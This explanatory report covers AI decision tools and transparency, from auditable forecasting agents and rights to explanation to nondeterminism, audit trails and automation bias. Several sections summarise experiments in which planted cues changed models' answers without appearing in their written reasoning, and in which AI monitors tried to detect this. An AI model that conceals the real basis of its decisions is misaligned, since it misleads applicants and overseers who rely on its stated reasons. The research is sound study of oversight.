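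A track record can also mislead. If researchers test a system on past events, its searches may turn up articles written after the outcome. Alur and colleagues built a filter to detect such leaks and also tested the system on questions that were still open. Forecasts made before the event are much better evidence of skill.

### A forecast with visible arithmetic

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, criticise forecasting agents that discuss evidence in prose and then attach a probability, with no calculation connecting the two. In their system, AuditForecast, a language model first chooses a simple quantitative model and calculates a base probability. It then looks for relevant news that the base probability doesn't already reflect, and gives each piece a multiplier for the odds.

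Suppose the agent has to forecast whether a share price of 100 euros will be above 105 on a certain date. It assumes that the price is as likely to rise as to fall and that its typical movement by then is about 9.3%. If the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve, these assumptions give a base probability of 30%. The agent then assigns a multiplier of 1.5 to news of strong sales and 0.8 to a weak stock market.

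The odds start at 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. Multiplying by 1.5 and 0.8 gives odds of 0.51, which is a probability of 0.51 / 1.51 = 34%.

The multiplier of 1.5 means the sales news is 1.5 times as likely if the price will end above 105 as if it won't. Multiplying is correct only if the pieces of news are independent given the outcome. If the agent counted the same sales news twice, the probability would rise from 30% to 49% instead of 39%. AuditForecast therefore tells the agent to merge or drop overlapping factors.

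Cao and colleagues tested the system on 831 questions that resolved in April and May 2026. The questions came from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi and from the benchmark FutureX. These are the Brier scores with the language model GPT-5.4:

| Method | Polymarket | Kalshi | FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditForecast | 0.1225 | 0.0870 | 0.0922 |
| Unstructured agent | 0.1342 | 0.1028 | 0.1274 |
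| Market price | 0.1494 | 0.1060 | – |

The square root of a Brier score gives the typical gap between a forecast and the outcome. On Polymarket, this gap was 35 percentage points for AuditForecast, 37 for the unstructured agent and 39 for the market. The advantage varied by topic. On Polymarket's sports questions, all three methods had Brier scores of about 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time.

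The base probability seems to account for most of the accuracy, at least for questions about whether a value will cross a threshold. On 369 such questions, the base probability alone scored 0.0980, and adding the multipliers improved the score only to 0.0938. Two models designed to extend a series of past values did worse, scoring about 0.124. The base probability is also the part with a formula and sources, which makes the forecast easier to check.

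The formula still leaves the agent a choice of data. For questions about stock price ranges, the agent used the same type of formula in 91.8% of forecasts, but it estimated price movements sometimes from past prices, sometimes from the prices of options (contracts whose value depends on future prices), and sometimes from both. In the example, an estimate of 7% instead of 9.3% would lower the base probability from 30% to 24%. An auditor can see this choice in the report and try the alternative.

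Anyone can confirm that multipliers of 1.5 and 0.8 turn 30% into 34%, but the multipliers themselves are harder to check because no formula shows where the 1.5 came from. If it were 2 instead, the answer would be 41%. The agent writes a short justification for each multiplier, but this helps only if the justification reflects what led the language model to choose the number.

Cao and colleagues checked the multipliers for stock forecasts against later events and found that 73% pointed in the right direction and 66% were about the right size, with overstatement much more common than understatement. Another language model did the rating and had access to what had happened to the stocks, so hindsight may have affected its judgments.

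The reports also showed what the agent had left out. Many stocks rose by 22 April 2026, largely because of news about a ceasefire with Iran. The agent gave this news a multiplier in only about half of its forecasts for that date, although the news often appeared in the search summaries. A reader of a prose forecast would struggle to tell whether the agent had ignored the news or considered it unimportant.

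It is less certain whether the structure itself improves accuracy. In a separate test on 37 events, AuditForecast scored 0.0764, compared with 0.0815 when the agent combined the same kind of evidence in prose. With so few events, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The larger tests are stronger evidence, but they cover only two months, and many questions about the same market can depend on the same news.

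### When people want reasons as well as accuracy

Someone who lives on the coast can use a forecast of where a hurricane will land to prepare, without knowing the model's reasons. A loan applicant has more reason to ask for an explanation, because the lender chose the rules and can change them. The applicant may want to dispute those rules or learn how to meet them next time.

Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people need explanations from powerful institutions they can't avoid. Without explanations, people can't influence the institutions' rules, adapt to them, or get mistakes corrected. Vredenburgh calls these abilities informed self-advocacy, and argues that such institutions are neither fair nor legitimate unless they make it possible. The argument applies to opaque human bureaucracies as well as to algorithms.

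An Australian system for detecting welfare debts shows why knowing a system's rule can be more useful than knowing its accuracy. It spread people's yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months, and nothing while claiming benefits in the other six, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and the system could then wrongly record a debt. A seasonal worker who knows the rule can point out this mistake, which they couldn't do if they knew only that the system is usually right.

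Evidence of unfairness may not be enough either. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh thinks most applicants wouldn't have known what to do with the same information. They would also need to know why the employer considered the test relevant to the job.

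To keep costs reasonable, Vredenburgh asks only for a general description of the rules and the reasons for them. An organisation could keep its complex model and explain it with simpler rules. Relying on simpler rules is the weakest part of the proposal, because they may be wrong about the person who asks for an explanation. *No right to an explanation* rejects Vredenburgh's conclusion more broadly, arguing that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions.

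A track record still matters under Vredenburgh's argument, because a lender that gives good reasons for a useless forecast still treats applicants badly. But a lender can't use its success rate to answer an applicant who says its rules are unfair or its data is wrong. The record is also incomplete, since the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Forecasting the effects of a policy

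Governments often want to know what a policy will do before they adopt it, and language models are building a track record of such forecasts too. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economic studies and asked them to predict the results. The findings came out after each model's training data ended, and the models couldn't search the web.

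GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 when the average effect in the other papers was used as the forecast. One standard deviation is the typical spread of the outcome among people. The models also gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges contained it about that often. Still, the evidence comes from only 21 papers, and results from the same paper may depend on the same circumstances.

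A minister who received such a forecast would know how accurate the method had been, but not how much of the prediction came from the policy, the available data or the model's assumptions. The forecast would lack what Savvaidou, Foudoukidou-Louka and colleagues (2026) call attributability in *The Fiscal and Economic Implications of Green Mandates*. An assessment has this property if people can trace its reported consequences to the historical data, the policy targets and openly adopted principles, and separate them from analysts' choices.

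Readable models can fail this test too. Savvaidou and colleagues use logistic regression, the method behind the lender's scorecard, as an example. In its usual form, it uses the link between each feature and the outcome, and its formula determines the effects of combinations. Suppose solar projects attracted private investors only in coastal regions. A regression with one coefficient for solar and one for coastal regions would attribute some of this effect to inland solar projects too. Everyone could read the coefficients, but neither the data nor the policy required the assumption that solar projects also attract investors inland.

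Savvaidou and colleagues propose changing the historical data only as much as needed to meet the policy target. For example, if 40 of 100 past power projects were green and cost an average of 120 million euros, while the other 60 averaged 90 million, the overall average is 102 million. If the target is for half of all projects to be green, the method gives each green project a weight of 1.25 and each other project a weight of 0.83. The average cost rises to 105 million, and anyone can trace the increase to the old costs and the new target.

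When Savvaidou and colleagues applied the method to electricity projects in a World Bank database, expected costs neither rose nor fell steadily as the green target increased. A minister can see and discuss the method's limits. It needs a large number of past projects, can't show whether green projects would become cheaper or more expensive if countries built more of them, and still requires someone to decide which projects count as green.

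*Anticipatory Governance in Data-Constrained Environments* (Yuwono, Tjondronegoro et al., 2025) provides a real example of a readable model whose results need careful interpretation. The researchers used survey data on 10,108 people in Pacific island countries to predict an index of digital financial literacy, the skills people need to use financial services online. They chose linear regression because it is transparent, and the model accounted for 95.9% of the variation in the index. It predicted that measures such as helping people own a device would raise the index by 5.5%.

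Yuwono and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviours the model changes are parts of the index. If an index is the average of ten yes-or-no answers and one of them is whether a person owns a phone, giving a phone to someone without one raises their index by a tenth of a point, even if they never use it for banking. A close fit is therefore unsurprising and is weak evidence of whether the policy would work. Yuwono and colleagues present the results as a guide to setting priorities, not as proof of cause and effect. To find out whether devices improve people's skills, a government would have to hand some out and measure what changes.

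## Do a language model's written reasons show what produced its decision?

AuditForecast relies on a language model's written justifications for its multipliers. A lender that lets a language model judge loan applications would rely on such justifications for the whole decision. LIME and SHAP are separate methods for explaining a model, whereas a language model writes its own explanation. That explanation may read like a loan officer's memo and still omit the factor that decided the outcome.

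### From instructions to verdict

Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a tool built on a language model that another company hosts. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) distinguishes the layers at which such a tool's behavior can vary between runs. The table adapts this scheme to the lender.

| Stage | What happens | Record needed to repeat it | Who can keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
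| Instructions | The lender's program sends the task and the credit rules | The exact text sent | Lender |
| Retrieved documents | The program adds passages from payslips and the credit policy | Copies of the passages, in order | Lender |
| Model version | The host runs a particular set of weights | The version name and the weights | Lender (name), host (weights) |
| Random sampling | Software picks each next word from several likely ones | The settings, the random seed and the conditions on the server | Lender (settings), host (conditions) |
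| Calls to other tools | The model requests a credit report and gets a reply | The request, the reply and the time | Lender and credit agency |
| Written reasons | The model produces an explanation | The full text | Host, and the lender if it receives the text |
| Verdict | A program reads "approve" or "refuse" from the text | The text and the program's version | Lender |

The lender can save everything it sends to the model and everything it receives back. If it saves only the verdict, a later rerun may use a newer credit report or a different passage from the policy, so the rerun would not be a repeat of the same decision.

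Random sampling needs some explanation. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the only realistic candidates are "refuse", with a score of 2.0, and "approve", with 1.2. The odds of "refuse" are then

e^((2.0 − 1.2) / T)

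where T is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the odds are 2.2 and the software picks "refuse" 69% of the time. At 0.5, it does so 83% of the time. At zero, it always picks the token with the highest score.

Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small difference between runs can grow. If one run produces a request for bank statements and another doesn't, the two decisions will be based on different documents.

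### Planting a cue

A language model generates its written reasons by the same process as its verdict. Reasons written after the verdict can't have caused it. Many models write their reasoning first, in text called a chain of thought, which can affect the verdict because it becomes part of the input. But the input still includes the application and the instructions, so the model may calculate its verdict from those without using the reasoning it wrote.

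Researchers test whether a language model's written reasons show what produced its decision by adding a cue to the input. Suppose a loan officer's note in an applicant's file reads "probably a refusal". If the model refuses the applicant with the note and approves the same applicant without it, the note changed the decision. Written reasons that mention only the debt ratio of 45 are then incomplete, because they omit the note.

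In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that planted cues, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure, changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested six kinds of cue on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a cue had affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

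Young extended the experiment to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a cue, and again with each of six cues pointing to the same wrong answer. One cue was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in a text cue. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging that it depended on the cue in 69.7% of these cases.

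The table shows results for six of the models. The last two columns come from a cruder search for keywords such as "professor". The first of these covers the reasoning, and the second covers the answer that a user would see.

| Model | Reasoning acknowledges cue | Keyword in reasoning | Keyword in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
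| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The gap between the last two columns matters most to an applicant, who would normally receive only the answer. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning usually contained a keyword for the cue, but its answers never did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, found that the reasoning and the answer diverged in this way in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. A lender that stores only the refusal letter would therefore discard the more informative text.

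The type of cue also made a large difference. In their reasoning, the models acknowledged 79.4% of cues presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of cues indicating that the model had chosen the same answer before. Model size made little difference, since two models with 32 billion parameters had acknowledgment rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Young also used a second method, which accepted a matching phrase as acknowledgment and sent only unclear cases to AI judges. It put the acknowledgment rate at 82.6% overall and raised Qwen3.5-27B's from 68.3% to 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1's higher rate in Young's test (74.8%, compared with 39% in Anthropic's) doesn't show that the model improved, because Young's cues were more explicit and the judge's standard was broader. Young ran each question only once without a cue, so some of the switches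 may be due to chance.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole approach, arguing that reasoning can leave out a cue without being unfaithful, because a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into written steps. This is a good reason not to call such reasoning false, but the refused applicant still couldn't dispute the loan officer's note, because the reasons didn't mention it.

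### Cues in documents and tool replies

Most of these experiments put the cue in the user's message, but much of the lender's information would arrive in documents or replies from other tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by giving 15 models signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in a tool's reply. Some cues stated the preference directly, while others required the model to infer it from raw material such as emails.

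Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than a mention of the cue. The reasoning had to state a decision to adapt the answer to the preference. They also calculated how often an answer followed the preference without such a statement:

hidden use = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)

If half of all answers follow the cue and the written reasoning for 60% of those includes its influence, then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers follow the cue with no mention of its influence.

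In all 15 models, hidden use was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool replies than for user messages. The reasoning was also less likely to state the decision when the model had to infer the preference. Telling the models to name the source of all relevant information narrowed the gap between tool replies and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because hidden use of user messages increased.

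A second AI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, couldn't reliably tell from the transcripts which answers had been adapted to a preference. Its AUC was 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. Seeing the reasoning as well as the answer raised the AUC by at most 0.02, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool. Preferences about politics or ethics are unlike facts about a borrower, so the rates may not carry over to lending. But the result is a reason for caution with any tool that takes most of its facts from files.

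### When the task needs the written steps

Written reasoning seems to be more informative when a model can't reach its answer without it. The strongest evidence is *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published in August 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gave models clues to maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts. Simple clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as solving a riddle in an email and adding 4 to the result.

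METR examined 21,272 responses to clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning. The reasoning in only three of them plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for working it out. This standard was looser than usual, since METR counted reasoning as faithful if it showed the steps without mentioning the clue. When METR required an explicit mention, the models weren't reliably faithful even with hard clues.

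Another model, OpenAI's o3, then read the reasoning without the clue and tried to detect whether there had been one. It caught 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on simple clues, though their use often went unmentioned in the reasoning.

A lender shouldn't expect the same success. If only 1% of its decisions depended on something improper, a detector with these rates would raise about four false alarms for every correct one. Detection is also easier in maths, where a correct answer without a derivation looks suspicious. A loan refusal that depended on an officer's note can cite a high debt ratio instead, and nothing will seem to be missing. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

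Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's written steps affect its answer. They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Gemma-2-9B, a small model, then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. The maths errors were changed numbers or operations, while the others were misleading statements, so Jia and Mu also compared the same kind of error on easy and hard problems. A numerical error led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic, about 16 times the rate on school maths.

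A correct answer after a planted error can mean that the model ignored its written steps, or that it noticed the error and fixed it. The experiment can't separate these two cases well. An AI judge classified between 4% and 89% of these correct answers as ignoring the error, depending on its instructions. A model trained specifically for reasoning carried fewer errors through to the answer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small programs to predict a model's final answer from its internal signals while it was still writing. On fairly easy questions, the programs could often predict the answer near the start, long before a reader could tell from the text. Stopping the model once its answer was clear from these signals saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, stopping early saved only 30%. On these harder questions,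 DeepSeek-R1's text and internal signals revealed the answer at about the same pace, but a clear gap remained for GPT-OSS-120B.

A loan application with three plain numbers may be an easy task in this sense. If so, the tool's reasons would be least reliable in routine cases, where the model can reach a decision before it writes them. None of these experiments used loan applications, so a lender would have to test this on its own tool. An applicant wants to know which of the stated reasons mattered, but most such tests judge a response as a whole, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out.

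### Predicting behaviour from one piece of reasoning

The lender could test the tool instead of relying on its written reasons. It could run an application ten times, then remove the loan officer's note and run it ten more times. If refusals drop from ten to four, the note accounts for 60% of them. Testing each part of an application with ten removable parts would take 110 runs, which is too many to do for every customer.

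Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a program to predict the results of such tests from the input, reasoning and answer of a single run. The program predicts either how likely the model is to give the same answer again or how much each part of the input affected the answer. They started with a copy of the original model's weights and trained the program on results recorded from many runs of that model.

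They compared the program with two much larger models that made the same predictions by reading the same text. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Model and prediction | Trained program | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B: same answer again | 0.740 | 0.267 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3.5-2B: effect of removing part of the input | 0.653 | 0.522 | 0.417 |
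| OLMo-3-7B-Think: effect of a planted hint | 0.800 | 0.768 | 0.668 |

Reading a model's reasoning was a poor way to tell whether its answer was stable. A model whose reasoning sounds confident may still answer differently next time. Readers were much better at detecting the effect of a hint, and Claude Opus 4.6 did almost as well as the trained program.

Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning carries information beyond its plain meaning. Their results for OLMo support this for stability, where the correlation fell from 0.568 to 0.316 when they withheld the reasoning from the program. But for the effect of removing part of the input, the correlation fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, so the program could predict that effect almost as well from the question and answer alone.

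The experiments covered two small models and three kinds of question, and the program often needed further training before it worked on a new kind. The program is also a black box. A lender might use its predictions to send unstable decisions to a loan officer, but couldn't give an applicant a predicted stability of 0.6 as a reason for refusal.

### Why a second run may give another verdict

An auditor who wants to repeat a refusal first has to control the random sampling. According to Hydari and Iqbal, a run is reproducible if the weights, the input, the sampling settings, the seed (the number that starts the random choices) and the numerical conditions are all the same. A temperature of zero removes the random choices.

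Even at temperature zero, identical requests can give different results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to how servers group requests from different customers into batches. For efficiency, the software adds numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. As in training, the order affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and so does adding another 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

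*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that such a difference matters when two tokens have nearly the same score, because it can change which one scores higher. In a close case, the applicant's verdict could depend on how many other people were using the service.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different responses, according to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. The count includes any difference in wording, so it doesn't measure how often the model's decision would change.

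The laboratory also wrote software that always adds numbers in the same order, regardless of batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this made all 1,000 responses identical, but that a basic version reduced processing speed by about 61.5%. Another system, LLM-42, checks and corrects only the requests that need a repeatable result, so the amount of extra processing depends on the number of those requests. A host could offer this for loan decisions and leave ordinary chat as it is.

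A repeatable verdict can still be arbitrary. If the tool refuses an applicant in 55% of random runs, fixing the seed will produce the same verdict every time, but a different seed might have reversed it. The lender can discover this only by running the application with many seeds, and could then use the majority verdict. If the tool refuses an applicant in 70% of runs, a single run has a 30% chance of approving them, while a majority vote over 11 runs has about an 8% chance.

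The host may also change the model. OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different results over time, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). OpenAI offers a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" to help them track such changes. If the fingerprint has changed, the lender knows that a rerun may not match the original decision, but can't use the fingerprint to restore the old system. Young couldn't rule out that the host had updated DeepSeek-R1 since Anthropic tested it.

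Companies also withdraw old models. If the weights were never public, nobody outside the company can then rerun a disputed decision. The lender can avoid this by keeping a copy of a model with public weights and running it on its own servers, where it may also be able to control the batches. The lender would then have to maintain the system itself.

### What an audit trail keeps

In January 2026, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposed a design to address a more basic problem. Organisations often can't say which version of a system was running. In the paper's example, a bank's mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable loan. Months later, the bank needs to know which model, instructions and sampling settings were in use when the assistant made the recommendation, and who had approved them. This information is often scattered across configuration files and emails.

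The audit trail is a single dated log. Software adds an entry whenever someone trains, tests or releases a model or changes its settings. People add entries for their own decisions, such as approving a release or waiving a safety check, and give their reasons and any conditions. An investigator could therefore see that a manager had approved the assistant only for a small trial and that the bank had later offered it to everyone.

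Each entry contains a hash of its own content combined with the previous entry's hash. If someone alters entry 40, its hash and every later one no longer match. An operator who controls the whole file could recalculate all the later hashes, so the protection is much stronger if an outsider holds a dated copy of one of them, which the design allows for.

It also covers cases where the lender and the host are separate companies. Each company keeps its own log, and the host can give the lender a signed reference to an entry. The reference includes the model's version and a hash but no trade secrets. The lender can then prove which version the host said it was running, but still can't run that version itself.

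For each request, the prototype logs only hashes of the input and output, the response time and, optionally, a short preview, which protects customers' privacy. A hash can confirm that a saved refusal letter is the original, but can't restore a lost one. To repeat the refusal, the lender would need a separate, more closely guarded store for the full input, the retrieved documents, the tools' replies and the written reasons. The design leaves the linking of records across several connected systems for later work.

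The log also records the order of events but not their causes. It might show that the lender changed its instructions on a Monday and that refusals rose on the Tuesday. To find out whether the new instructions caused the rise, the lender would have to run the same applications several times under each version, which is possible only if it still has access to the model.

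## Do AI decision tools make organisations more or less transparent?

The effect of an AI decision tool on transparency depends on what it replaces. If a lender used a tool with an audit trail in place of loan officers, it would know more about the tool than about the officers. It could look up the instructions the tool received on the day of a refusal, but it would have no record of what an officer was thinking. The lender would become harder to check if the same tool replaced a published scorecard.

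| What a neural network replaces | What outsiders could do before | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A published rule, such as "refuse anyone with more than two missed payments" | Apply the rule themselves | Nobody can work out a decision from the rule |
| A readable score, such as the three-feature scorecard | Recalculate a refusal and find out what would reverse it | They need access to the network to do either |
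| A loan officer's judgement | Ask for reasons and appeal to a manager | Someone with access can rerun the same application with one fact changed |

### Asking a program and asking a person

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove than it is when humans decide, even if nobody can tell from a program's code what it will do.

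In one example, a woman sues a property company that has hired fewer women than men. The company says it values work experience, and the men had more of it. Its managers judged each applicant as a whole, so the court can't tell whether experience was the real reason or an excuse the company thought of later.

If the company had used a trained model, her lawyers could have asked for the model, the training program and the data. Experts could have changed each applicant's sex in the data and run the model again. In the example, they find that the model treats men and women alike, but that the company trained it to predict sales in an employee's first year, which puts women at a disadvantage. Predicting sales over two years would remove the disadvantage and hardly reduce total sales, so the company would find it hard to defend its choice of first-year sales.

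Managers may also sincerely give the wrong reason for a decision. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who had shoppers choose among four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Researchers run a similar test on language models by planting cues in the input and checking whether the model's stated reasons include them.

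A loan officer who blames the debt ratio for a refusal could be making the same mistake if the real reason was a missed payment. The lender can't check by showing the officer the same application without the missed payment, because the officer will remember the first version.

Kleinberg and colleagues go too far, however, in calling experiments on human decision-makers impossible. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented CVs to American employers. CVs with typically white names got about 50% more replies than CVs with typically Black names. Such tests can reveal an average difference between groups, but they can't explain why a manager rejected a particular person. Running a model repeatedly can at least help explain its decision about one person.

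The advantage of algorithms also depends on access to them. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make organisations store all the components, including the training data, and let others experiment with them. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. According to Chicago Booth, they expect resistance because storing the data is expensive and companies don't want to reveal how their algorithms work.

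### Amsterdam measured its caseworkers too

Cities rarely compare a tool with the people it is meant to replace, but Amsterdam did so with its welfare model, the additive model with 15 features. Caseworkers had been deciding which applications needed investigation. The city wanted a model that would help it investigate fewer people, find more real problems and treat groups fairly.

Before the pilot, the city calculated how often the caseworkers and the model wrongly selected people from different groups. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, both were biased, but in different ways. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly select women than men, and seemed less likely to wrongly select non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. The first version of the model was 30% more likely to wrongly select non-Dutch applicants than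 Dutch ones.

Building the model thus led the city to examine its caseworkers as well. The city also had to state what it meant by fairness, a choice caseworkers could leave implicit in their own work. It chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because an unnecessary investigation can be distressing.

The city found the bias only when it checked whether flagged people really needed investigating. Reading the model's curves would not have been enough, because none of the 15 features was nationality or sex. In the pilot, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city could no longer tell whether caseworkers would have done better, because the model had completely taken over the first selection.

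Amsterdam's attitude mattered as much as the type of model it used. The city released its code and documents as soon as journalists asked, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, whereas Rotterdam took a year to hand over its model file. Amsterdam had chosen a readable model, consulted welfare recipients and tested for bias, but the model was no more effective than the caseworkers.

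The city's official description of the model, the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, doesn't give the results of the pilot. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still says that it assesses applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### Control moves to suppliers

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the AI systems governments use into five types. It starts from written rules instead of human judgement, and finds that organisations tend to lose control as systems become more general.

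| Type | How it gets its rules | What the organisation can still control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write them | The rules themselves | Florida's ACCESS system for benefits |
| Glass-box (readable) | Training, with results that experts can inspect | The training data and the choice of model | A score from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania |
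| Black-box | Training for one task, with results that experts can't inspect | Usually the data and training | Amazon's abandoned program for screening CVs |
| General-purpose | A supplier's training for many tasks | Mainly the instructions and how staff use the system | New York City's MyCity chatbot |
| Agentic | The same, but the system can also act on its own | Limits on its actions, and monitoring while it runs | Estonia's planned version of its Bürokratt assistant |

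Hand-coded systems can also be hard to understand, because they can have thousands of overlapping rules. Even a simple rule can have effects that nobody intended. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone unemployed for more than six months without a break, which could exclude women on maternity leave.

Organisations lose the most control when they use general-purpose models. A lender that trains its own neural network can't interpret it, but can still check which loans it was trained on and train it again. If the lender rents a language model, another company has chosen the training data and design. The lender may then be unable to tell whether a biased result comes from the data, the design or its own instructions.

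Organisations may also leave testing to the supplier. New York launched its MyCity chatbot to help business owners understand local rules, but didn't test it enough on that task. The chatbot wrongly told them that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, a mistake that a supplier's general test scores wouldn't have revealed.

The typology describes a tendency, because control depends on contracts as well as technology. Houston's teacher ratings came from a statistical model built for one task, but the school district couldn't check them because SAS kept the method secret. A public body that runs a language model with public weights on its own servers might have more control than Houston did.

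Combining several suppliers' products can also introduce errors. Suppose one company's program extracts income from applicants' payslips and another's calculates their risk using the lender's scorecard. An applicant with a debt ratio of 45 and no missed payments earns 2,500 euros a month. The first program correctly reports 2,500, but the second requires yearly income and enters 2.5 thousand euros instead of 30 thousand. The estimated risk rises from 14% to 22%, and the lender refuses the loan.

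Both programs have done what their makers promised. The mistake is in the connection between them, so neither supplier would find it by testing its own product. The lender could find it by running a few test applications through the whole system, if it still employs someone who knows what the answers should be.

### What model developers disclose

An organisation that rents a model depends on what the developer is willing to reveal. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses its main data sources. The table gives the results from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

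| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points from the year before, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between 2 and 6 points each.

The averages exaggerate how much companies' behaviour changed. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and made several others harder to meet, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It also added companies, some of which scored poorly. Part of the earlier rise also came from a change in method, since the 2024 edition asked companies to submit reports and let them disclose new information there. In 2025, the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including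 Mistral and Anthropic.

However, some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not, even though it was among the three highest scorers.

Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. A lender therefore can't tell from a high test score whether the model can solve new problems or was trained on the answers.

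A developer that publishes a model's weights may still disclose little else about it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released weights for their main models but averaged only 30 points for transparency. Their customers may know little about the training data.

The index covers only public information. A large bank might persuade a supplier to answer its questions privately, but a small lender has less bargaining power, and an applicant has none.

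### How often reviewers correct a wrong output

Many organisations promise that a person will review what the software proposes. Such a review makes the decision more transparent only if the reviewer can form an independent view and is willing to disagree.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists sort each breast scan into a standard category after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 scans in the main set.

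| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the scans for which the tool's suggestion was wrong. The experiment was small, and a good tool would make mistakes much less often than this one did. Rarer mistakes might make reviewers even less alert.

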